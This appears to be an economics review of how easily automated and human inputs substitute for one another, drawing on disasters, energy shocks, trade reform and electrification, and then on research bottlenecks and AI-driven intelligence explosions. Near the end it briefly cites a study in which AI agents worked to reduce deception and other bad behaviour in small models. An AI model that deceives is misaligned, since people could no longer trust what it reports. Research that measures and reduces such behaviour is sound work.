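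The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. They estimate that it would have lowered growth by only 0.21 points if firms inside and outside the area hadn't traded with each other. The estimates come from a model, so they depend on its elasticities as well as on the observed fall in sales.

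Those elasticities differ from the ones in the American studies. Over the year, inputs from different firms were weak substitutes, with σ slightly above one, while intermediate goods as a whole were complements to capital and labor. The difference is partly due to what the studies count as an input. Two Japanese firms may sell nearly identical screws, whereas a Japanese-owned car plant in Ohio may need a part that only its parent company makes. Baqaee and Farhi also note that firms within an industry tend to be substitutes even where industries are complements.

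Enghin Atalay's 2017 study of US industries infers σ from how industries' output and purchases move together over the business cycle. Baqaee and Farhi report its estimates as about 0.001 between the products of different industries, such as steel and electricity, and 0.4 to 0.8 between intermediate goods and the combination of capital and labor. A 2014 draft put the first figure at 0.03, according to Boehm and colleagues. Unlike the disaster studies, this approach has no visible event that changed supply, and Carvalho and colleagues observe that it needs strong assumptions to identify which shocks occurred.

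| Study | What supplied the variation | Time horizon | σ between materials | σ between materials and capital plus labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, Japanese-owned firms | 2011 earthquake | Six months | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Boehm and colleagues, other multinationals | 2011 earthquake | Six months | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Boehm and colleagues, US-only firms | 2011 earthquake | Six months | 0.42 | 0.03 |
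| Carvalho and colleagues | 2011 earthquake | One year | Slightly above 1 | Below 1 |
| Atalay | Inferred industry shocks | Business cycle | About 0.001 | 0.4–0.8 |

All three studies find complementarity, but the earthquake studies find more of it between materials and the firm's own capital and labor, while Atalay finds more of it among materials. This is partly a matter of definition, because the earthquake studies can count the same product from different places as separate materials, and these are easier to substitute for one another than products from different industries.

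Baqaee and Farhi's model of 88 US industries provides an indirect check. With elasticities close to Atalay's and workers who can't change industries, sales shares over four years vary about as much as in reality (0.267 versus 0.27). If workers can move, the same elasticities produce too little variation (0.176), but a lower set produces slightly too much (0.307). The observed variation is therefore good evidence against a σ of one, at which sales shares would hardly move, but it can't show how much is due to low elasticities and how much to low mobility.

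### From months to decades

Over a few weeks or months, a firm has to work with its existing products, machines and contracts. A car maker that lacks a part can wait for deliveries to resume, which usually takes less time than redesigning the car around a different part. Boehm and colleagues stress that an elasticity depends on how long a shock lasts and that estimates tend to be larger for permanent changes. Their own estimates are for firms whose supply chains were essentially fixed.

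Given more time, firms look for alternatives. An earlier version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships. This may be one reason the one-year estimate of σ between materials is higher than the six-month estimates. Inventories, by contrast, make σ look higher than it is over short periods, because a firm can draw on its stock of parts to maintain output for a while without substituting other inputs.

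Workers also have more time to move. Consider an industry with sales of 2 percent of GDP that becomes infinitely productive. If σ is 0.03 and workers stay where they are, as in the months after an earthquake, GDP rises by 0.06 percent. If workers can move, it rises by 2.1 percent, and if they can move and σ is 0.5, it rises by 4.1 percent. If the last case is the right one for several decades of automation, using the first would understate the gain by a factor of almost 70.

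Disasters also differ from automation because they take away an input that firms had planned to use, while automation makes an input plentiful. Measuring how much output a car plant loses when a part is missing does little to help predict how the plant would redesign its work if engineering or accounting became nearly free.

A firm with years to adjust can do everything it could have done in months, so the short-run estimates are best read as lower bounds on long-run σ. Since σ can't be negative, a lower bound near zero rules out almost nothing. Long-run σ could still be low, because some inputs, such as a car's wheels, have no replacement under any design. Lasting changes in the supply of an input, such as Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022, are better evidence of long-run σ than parts shortages that last a few months.

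## Whether substitution becomes easier as production is reorganized

Short-run estimates of σ between purchased inputs are often close to zero, but automation will take years or decades. Given time, firms can replace equipment, switch techniques, redesign products and pay for research into their bottlenecks. Each of these should make a shortage of one task less costly. However, σ may fall as automation advances, because the tasks that are hardest to replace take up a growing share of costs.

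### More time to adjust

Economists use the name "Le Chatelier principle" for the idea that people respond more to a change the longer they have to adjust. Paul Samuelson introduced it to economics in 1947. A glassmaker facing expensive gas can't switch a furnace to fuel oil overnight, for example, but may manage it within a year. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, prove a general version. A firm chooses its actions x to maximize

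F(x, θ) − C(x − x₀)

where θ is the condition that changed, such as the price of gas, x₀ is what the firm did before, and C is the cost of adjusting. In the long run, C disappears. The short-run choice then lies somewhere between x₀ and the long-run choice.

The proof assumes very little about C, only that undoing part of an adjustment never makes it more expensive. This allows for one-time costs and for changes that are impossible at first. The proof assumes more about F, because the firm's choices have to reinforce one another. If one choice replaces another instead, the first response can shrink with time. For example, a household might turn down the thermostat this winter, then turn it back up after insulating the house next summer.

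The principle also gives only the direction of the change. It is consistent with σ rising from 0.05 to 0.1 or from 0.05 to 3.

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 shows how much even a little substitution can matter. Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas. In March 2022, economists including Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick forecast that a complete cutoff would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Russia reduced its deliveries in June and ended them by September.

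Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 was 20 percent below its earlier level, and industrial gas use was 26 percent below. GDP fell by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals fell by close to 20 percent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the losses did not spread down the supply chain.

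Gas made up about 1 percent of German spending. At that share, losing 20 percent of the gas lowers output by 20 percent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0, by 2.7 percent if it is 0.05 and by 0.2 percent if it is 1. Most of the predicted damage therefore depended on whether σ was zero or just very low. Gas's share of spending rose from about 1 to 4 percent while gas use fell by a fifth, so the price rose roughly fivefold. If the price alone caused the fall in use, σ was about 0.14.

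The comparison with the forecasts is imperfect, since nobody knows what GDP would have been without the cutoff, and GDP excludes the income that Germans lost by paying more for imported gas. Still, the loss could have been 12 percent only if the economy would otherwise have boomed. The case is strong evidence against σ = 0, but a σ of 0.14 is also very low. At that value, infinite productivity in half of the economy would raise output by only 12 percent if nobody changed jobs.

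Imports also accounted for much of the adjustment. Extra gas from other countries replaced a third of Germany's earlier consumption, and firms imported gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them. Imports help when a shortage is local, but they would help much less if every country automated the same tasks and ran short of the same human work.

### Seven years in Indian factories

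India's 1991 trade reform gave firms longer to adapt. The government unexpectedly made large cuts to import tariffs, bringing them from widely varying levels to around 30 percent. Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, compare what manufacturing plants spent on their inputs in 1989 and 1996. Like the studies of consumers, they infer σ from how relative spending responds to relative prices. Since plants' own demand can affect prices, they use only the part of each price change that the tariff cuts predict.

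They estimate a σ of 3.1 (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 4.4) between eight broad categories of materials, such as metals, wood and paper, and rubber and plastics. But σ is only 0.4 between energy, materials and services, and 0.6 between purchased inputs and the combination of capital and labor. If metals become 10 percent more expensive relative to plastics, plants end up using about 26 percent less metal relative to plastics. If energy becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to materials, the ratio of energy to materials falls by only about 4 percent.

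Tariff cuts could also have biased the estimate by giving plants access to better materials, but the results are the same for plants that never used imported materials. σ was no higher in industries that went through other reforms at the time.

A later version of the study, *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026), finds much lower elasticities over shorter periods and for more temporary price changes. This is better evidence that time raises σ than a comparison with the 2011 earthquake, because in that comparison the country, the inputs and the kind of shock all differ. Seven years may cover most of the adjustment. *The long and short run of trade elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023), which Peter and Ruane cite, finds that trade takes seven to ten years to respond fully to a tariff change, and that the value of trade eventually falls by about 2 percent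 for each 1 percent increase in tariffs.

Peter and Ruane conclude, contrary to Jones's work on weak links, that higher productivity in one sector can have large effects on the whole economy. In their model, closing the productivity gap with the United States in a single sector raises consumption by 29 percent more, on average, than it would if σ were one. Their conclusion is convincing for sectors whose products have close substitutes. But a plant with unlimited plastics still needs energy, services, machines and workers, and σ between these groups was below one even after seven years. The estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore more relevant than the estimate of 3.1 to whether output hits a ceiling.

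### Rigid techniques in a flexible economy

Firms can also substitute by changing techniques, even when each technique requires tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a firm has 10 units of human task B and can buy any amount of automated task A. For each unit of output, a hands-on technique uses one unit of each task, while a machine-heavy technique uses four units of A and half a unit of B.

| Units of A | Output, hands-on only | Output, machine-heavy only | Output, best mix |
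|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 45 | 10 | 11.25 | 15 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

With 45 units of A, the firm does best by making 5 units of output with the hands-on technique and 10 with the machine-heavy one. Between 10 and 80 units of A, it can make up for scarce human work by shifting from the hands-on technique to the machine-heavy one, although neither allows substitution on its own. Beyond 80 units, it has no other technique to shift to, and output stops growing.

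A third technique that used 16 units of A and a quarter of a unit of B would raise the limit to 40. If firms could always find another technique that quadrupled the use of A and halved the use of B, the best techniques would all lie on the curve Y = A^(1/3) × B^(2/3). This is a Cobb-Douglas function, with a σ of one and no such limit. Economists call such a curve the envelope of the techniques.

Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that many rigid firms can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives a similar result from research. Each new idea is a rigid technique, Y = min(bK, aL), where K is capital, L is labor, and a and b are random. Jones assumes that a and b follow independent Pareto distributions, in which very good ideas are rare but never vanishingly so. The chance that a given technique produces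 more than some amount y is then proportional to

(y/K)^(−β) × (y/L)^(−α) = K^β × L^α × y^(−(α+β))

where α and β measure how quickly better values of a and b become rare. Capital and labor affect this chance only through the product K^β × L^α, so the expected output of the best technique has the Cobb-Douglas form.

The result that σ is exactly one depends on these assumptions. *A new class of production functions* lets a and b depend on each other and derives a wider family of functions. More importantly, the result describes techniques that research has already found, or will find if good ideas never run out. Firms have had little reason to look for techniques that use a thousand units of an automated task for each unit of human work, so the envelope may end well before that point.

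*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) shows that the economy's capital-labor elasticity reflects both substitution within plants and shifts of business between them. These shifts matter more when plants differ more in how much capital they use. Moll and colleagues suggest that German industry leaders underestimated how well the economy could adapt because they thought about single production processes rather than these shifts.

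### Redesigning factories and telephone exchanges

New techniques often require new buildings, equipment and jobs. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories moved from steam and water power to electric motors between 1880 and 1930. In older factories, a central engine drove the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners just added electric motors that each drove a group of machines through a section of shafting. Factories changed more when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter, single-story buildings.

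The productivity gains from electrification came late. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. Owners had waited to electrify partly because it didn't pay to scrap old plants that still worked.

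Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, but mass immigration from Europe had also ended, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, and employers had become more selective. The episode does not provide an estimate of σ, since productivity can rise without any change in σ. It does show that owners who put a new machine into an old layout may get only a small part of its eventual benefit.

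Automation took even longer at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Mechanical call switching dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) attribute the early delay to the fact that operators were central to the business. Connecting calls affected equipment, prices, billing and customer relations, so AT&T had to change all of these along with the switchboard. AT&T was a huge company that made its own equipment, so a lack of money or expertise can't explain the delay.

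The later delay was due more to the size of local markets. A telephone exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Machines therefore saved much work in cities but little in small towns, which were the last to automate.

Some technologies spread faster. Feigenbaum and Gross note that farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because it required few other changes. Barcode scanning needed inventory software, staff training and new labels from suppliers. An insurer could likely adopt AI that drafts letters with few other changes, but AI that runs its claims process would require more reorganization, as call switching did. Some reorganization, such as grouping tasks into AI chains, requires no new buildings and could happen much faster.

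### Research on whatever is scarce

Firms can also pay for research that reduces how much of a scarce input they need. Energy is the best-studied example. *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change* (Känzig and Williamson) estimates a σ of only 0.026 between fossil energy and other inputs in the United States within a quarter of a year. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) also finds a very low short-run σ, but estimates that energy-saving technology began to improve rapidly with the oil shocks of the 1970s. In the global model of *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), such research keeps cost shares fairly stable in the long run, as a σ near one would.

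This research produces machines that need less energy, rather than making it easier to replace energy with other inputs on existing machines. Over several decades, the two effects can look the same in the data.

Energy prices may not be the main reason for research into energy-saving technology. Känzig and Williamson find that energy price shocks account for only about a third of the variation in this technology after eight years, and that they crowd out other innovation. They attribute more of the variation to breakthroughs unrelated to energy prices, and link those breakthroughs to government programs such as Energy Star. Their method may understate the role of scarcity because it attributes to breakthroughs as much as possible of the variation that other shocks don't explain. Governments may also have started the programs in response to earlier energy scarcity.

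The incentive to improve a lagging task can be very large. In the two-task example at σ = 0.5, once task A has improved a thousandfold, a 1 percent improvement in task B is worth about a thousand times as much as a 1 percent improvement in A. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this incentive out, because new ideas in the model apply to all tasks. A strong incentive makes weak links less likely to stay as they are, though it doesn't guarantee that attempts to improve them will succeed.

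*Data-Driven Automation* describes how machines could improve at weak links without anyone planning it. Suppose machine productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data collected from doing that task. In a CES economy, firms divide their machines so that each automated task's output is proportional to its machine productivity raised to the power σ. Each task generates new data in proportion to its output, and therefore in proportion to D^(ησ). If ησ is less than one, data grow by a larger percentage at tasks with less data, so those tasks catch up.

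If one automated task has 100 times as much data as another and η is 0.5, machines are ten times as productive at the data-rich task. At σ = 0.3, firms put five times as many machines into the data-poor task, and the data-rich task produces only twice as much new data as the data-poor one. At σ = 3, firms put 100 times as many machines into the data-rich task, which produces 1,000 times as much new data and extends its lead. When tasks are strong complements, firms therefore direct machines, and the learning that comes with them, to the weak links.

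Even so, the economy in this model approaches full automation only slowly. If the stock of machines does not grow, the human share of tasks falls as a power law. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to time and took 90 years to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, it would take another 900 years to reach 0.1 percent. Firms also neglect the benefit of their data to others, so a planner would initially assign even more machines to data-poor tasks than firms do. The conclusion assumes that more data keep making machines better at every task, which is uncertain for the hardest ones.

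### Why σ can fall as automation advances

A single elasticity of substitution (σ) for the whole economy averages over many substitutions, some easy and some hard. As the easy ones run out, the average depends more on the hard ones.

Consider a clinic where AI and doctors both give consultations, and nurses give hands-on treatment. AI consultations (A) and doctors' consultations (B) are good substitutes, with a σ of 2. Consultations as a whole (M) and treatment (T) are complements, with a σ of 0.5. With equal weights,

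M = (½ × √A + ½ × √B)²

Y = 1/(½ × 1/M + ½ × 1/T)

All three start at 1. The table shows what happens when only AI consultations increase. The last column gives the elasticity between AI consultations and all human work in the clinic.

| AI consultations | Output | Output if σ stayed at 1 | Cost share of treatment | σ between AI and human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 81% | 0.63 |
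| 100 | 1.94 | 3.16 | 97% | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 5.62 | 99.6% | 0.51 |

At the start, AI gains cost share from doctors as fast as consultations lose it to treatment, so σ is exactly one. Once AI does most consultations, doctors have little cost share left to lose, and σ falls toward 0.5. Output can never exceed 2, or 4 if the doctors all moved to treatment and were as good at it as the nurses, but an economist who measured σ at the start would conclude that output had no limit. An estimate from the early stages of automation, or from the pandemic's shift to remote work, can therefore be much too high for the later stages.

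The Indian estimates also show that materials substitute easily for one another but are complements to other inputs. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2025) finds that US sectors differ in how easily they can replace inputs, and that ignoring these differences misstates the effect of severe shocks.

However, σ can rise if some products need no scarce human task and buyers accept them as good substitutes for products that do, because spending will then shift toward them. A drug that made hands-on treatment unnecessary would have this effect at the clinic. The argument for a falling σ therefore depends on whether nearly everything people want requires some task that machines can't do.

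Reorganization can also create new essential tasks. David and Wright note that electrified plants were more vulnerable to disruption, which made reliable, experienced workers more valuable. Once shops relied on scanners, suppliers had to put a readable barcode on every package. In Kremer's model, better teams choose more complex products, which have more steps that can go wrong. New standards for AI could add human tasks, for example by requiring a doctor to approve every prescription. Nobody seems to have measured whether redesign removes more weak links than it adds.

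### One year, ten years and fifty

Over one year, firms mostly have to work with the equipment and products they already have. The estimates for energy and specialized parts suggest a σ between zero and about 0.2. Reorganization and a falling σ have little time to affect output, which depends mainly on stocks, imports and how easily workers can move.

If automation is moderate, the effect of time probably dominates over ten years. The Indian data suggest that σ can rise above one among similar inputs and to around 0.5 between broad groups. But if machines took over most tasks within those ten years, the falling σ would probably matter more, because the remaining tasks would be the hardest to replace and firms would have had little time to develop techniques that need less of them.

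Over fifty years, redesign and research probably matter most. Firms eventually reorganized factories and telephone exchanges around the new machines, and energy use grew far more slowly than output after the 1970s. Even so, a long-run σ above one is far from certain, because the income share of computers fell after 2000 even though firms had decades to find uses for cheap computing. The long-run gain is likely to come mostly from automating weak links or making them more productive, and less from doing more of the other tasks instead.

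Outside computing, there is hardly any evidence on inputs that became a thousand times cheaper, and long-run data can't easily separate easier substitution from better technology. The historical delays also depended partly on how quickly people could design new processes and do research. AI already does a growing share of both, so changes that once took fifty years could happen much faster. The time needed to construct buildings, replace machinery and change regulations may shrink much less.

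## Weak links in research and the production of ideas

Research can relieve a weak link in production, but it also consists of tasks and has weak links of its own. For example, software may propose a thousand drug candidates overnight, while a biologist still needs months to test one of them in animals.

Complementarity matters more in research than in goods production. A car plant that runs short of inspectors makes fewer cars that year, but a laboratory that runs short of something essential finds fewer ideas, which leaves technology at a lower level in every later year. Later research is then slower too, because better technology speeds up the search for new ideas. A weak link in research therefore slows the feedback that explosive growth depends on.

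### A laboratory with plenty of thinking and few experiments

Suppose an AI company improves its algorithms through thinking and experiments. AI systems do all the thinking, and a fixed number of people set up and check the experiments. Better algorithms let the company run more AI systems on the same chips, so the amount of thinking rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, A. The yearly improvement in A is

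A^φ × F(thinking, experiments)

F is research effort, a CES function with equal weights. φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas. When φ is below one, a given research effort produces slower percentage growth as A rises. With φ at 0.5, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples. The table shows the growth rate of A as a multiple of its initial value.

| Algorithm quality (A) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
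|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1 | 8.4 |

At σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however much thinking AI does, so progress slows as ideas become harder to find. At σ = 2, the extra thinking more than makes up for that difficulty, and progress keeps speeding up.

Aghion and colleagues derive the general result by applying their model of goods production to ideas, with researchers in place of other workers. As with goods, a one-time increase in the share of tasks automated raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, as long as σ and φ are both below one.

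Growth stays higher if automation continues. When firms automate a constant fraction q of the remaining human research tasks each year, the long-run growth rate of technology is

(growth in researchers + q/(1−σ)) / (1−φ)

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and φ is 0.5. Without automation, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If firms automate 0.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.3, technology grows by 4 percent a year, because researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

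At σ = 1, by contrast, partial automation can make output infinite at a finite date. This happens if the automated share of research tasks exceeds (1−φ) times the human share of goods production. If φ is 0.5 and machines do a third of goods production, they need to do only a little more than a third of research. Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the published proof, but the result stands. With σ below one, no fixed share short of 100 percent is enough unless φ is very high.

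Even full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. In the model, φ must also be above zero, and it may not be if the easiest ideas are found first. Aghion and colleagues note that AI may make researchers better at finding ideas without changing which ideas there are to find. Incentives can also be a weak link. If each innovation displaces the last one almost immediately, a firm earns too little to pay human researchers for the steps that only they can do.

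### What research spending implies

Benjamin Jones, who wrote that paper with Aghion and Charles Jones, later made the bottleneck easier to measure in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget that it can move freely among tasks. If machines account for a share s of research spending and become infinitely productive, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)), as in the earlier formula with reallocation. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD data, so s is about one third. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast. But much of the other spending goes to buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labor tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

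An increase of 44 percent would still matter a great deal, because it would raise productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, living standards would then rise about 50-fold instead of about 15-fold.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks that researchers now do. The table applies Benjamin Jones's formula to machines that are infinitely productive at their tasks, starting from a machine share of one third.

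| Share of human research tasks automated | Speed of progress, σ = 0.3 | Speed of progress, σ = 0.5 | Speed of progress, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 |

To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about 53 percent of human research tasks at σ = 0.5 and about 70 percent at σ = 0.3. If it takes over a smaller share, progress can't speed up tenfold, however intelligent the AI is. The share of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them, at least once it does them well. Pure mathematics and software design could speed up greatly because they consist almost entirely of thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

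Faster research in a few fields also may not speed up economic growth by as much. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. Much longer lives, for example, would require progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, because a patient cured of one can still die of another.

The evidence for σ = 0.5 in research is thin. It comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found complementarity in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and a value of about 0.5 in the median field. But the study measured how team members' contributions combine, such as whether a strong coauthor can make up for a weak one, and not whether more data analysis can make up for fewer experiments.

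Benjamin Jones also points out that computers have sped up matrix inversion far more than economics has advanced. This is weak evidence for a low σ. If a task accounts for 1 percent of research costs and becomes a billion times more productive, research output rises by only 23 percent even at σ = 1. The example rules out easy substitution, but it can't distinguish σ = 0.5 from σ = 1, and that difference determines whether partial automation can cause an explosion.

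### Can thinking replace computing power?

Feedback could be fastest in AI research, since AI systems would be improving AI. Its experiments run on computers, so the scarce input may be computing power ("compute") instead of people. Optimists argue that better researchers choose and design experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. Skeptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea on a large model.

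Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ between compute and research labor. They ask whether better algorithms alone could produce explosive progress once AI can replace human researchers, if the number of chips stays fixed. This is plausible if σ is above one. If σ is below one, explosive progress requires φ to be above one, which would mean that a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

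Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compare the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. In the first version of the model, research uses raw compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58. In the second version, research uses experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

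The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of raw compute and the other uses the price of a full-size experiment. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than compute prices fell, so a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. Under that measure, the same rise in compute's share of spending suggests that the two are complements.

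Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. The number of full-size experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, which makes it almost impossible to learn how companies respond when it does. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

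The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell to 0.89, which is below the dividing line of one but not statistically distinguishable from it. They nonetheless report that their results were qualitatively similar in every check they ran.

Which version is closer to the truth may depend on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, a fixed stock of chips allows a thousand times as many experiments. A constant advantage like this wouldn't change the long-run result, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments would loosen the compute constraint.

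Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI post that, for lack of a better figure, cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, but even at 0.7, a shortage of compute could allow a large acceleration before stopping it. If thinking accounted for half of research costs, unlimited thinking would raise research effort fivefold before the lack of compute prevented any further gain.

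In an online reply to critics, Whitfill makes a related concession that progress could explode for a while and then fizzle out if σ starts above one and falls as AI labor becomes abundant. In the clinic example, σ fell in a similar way.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of one might not be enough for an intelligence explosion either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers a Cobb-Douglas model in which compute accounts for two thirds of research effort. This cuts the return to additional thinking to about a third, below the level at which progress would sustain itself. The paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

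In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and try to measure the feedback without estimating σ. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They roughly calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent.

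Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's AI models had gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, roughly 60 percent of the gain required in the model. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, since engineers' work is only part of research. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the most recent points may have raised productivity by more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate is therefore evidence that the feedback was too weak over the period as a whole, but not that it will remain too weak.

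### When automation outruns the bottleneck

Most of these models have a single research sector. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of sectors that improve one another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which in turn help researchers write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

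Growth can therefore accelerate when sectors improve each other, even if it would slow in each sector alone. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly flow of improvements by 0.4 percent in software and 0.7 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises it by 0.4 percent in chips and 0.7 percent in software. Growth would slow in either sector alone, because 0.4 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, the flow of improvements in each rises by 1.1 percent, so growth accelerates. If the effect on the other sector were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the total would be 0.9, and growth would slow.

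In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. They also find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues, whose limit on growth applies only while the human share of research tasks stays fixed.

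*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI when research tasks are complements. Better AI gets more research out of each chip, and it can do tasks that only people could do before. The second effect relieves the shortage of human work. In the laboratory example at σ = 0.5, progress would accelerate if each doubling of algorithm quality reduced the human share of research tasks by more than about 16 percent. At σ = 0.3, the reduction would have to exceed about 22 percent.

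These thresholds don't look out of reach, but they have to be met repeatedly, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which automating human work doesn't fix. More chips would help, and the network model allows for them, but building factories and power plants takes longer than improving software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the probability of feedback sustaining an acceleration at about 50 percent through software alone and about 80 percent through chip production. These are informed guesses, but they reflect the same concern about fixed compute.

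### Is judgment a weak link?

If AI can do most of the thinking in research, the task people most often expect humans to keep is judging which problems and ideas are worth pursuing. *AI in Science*, for example, assumes in its model that human judgment is indispensable where data are sparse and researchers have to weigh trade-offs. Recent evidence on this assumption is mixed.

AI is very strong where someone can check the result. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026. This problem in the theory of computation had been open since the late 1970s. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in small AI models. The agents' best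 methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI does worse at predicting which research is more promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose between the proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

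With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the best model may have been barely better than chance. But the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project would succeed, so a model with better judgment than theirs could score badly. Results from Anthropic are more favorable to AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark compared human researchers with AI on decisions in AI research, and an Anthropic model beat the humans 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. AI may judge the next step in a project better than it judges whole proposals.

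Poor judgment is a weak link only if nothing else can make up for it. Suppose that one proposal in each pair works and a cheap experiment can test either one. A laboratory that tries its preferred proposal first needs 1.23 experiments on average if it chooses correctly 77 percent of the time, and 1.40, only 14 percent more, if it chooses correctly 60 percent of the time. The agents in Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' study may have done so well because they worked on failures that they could measure.

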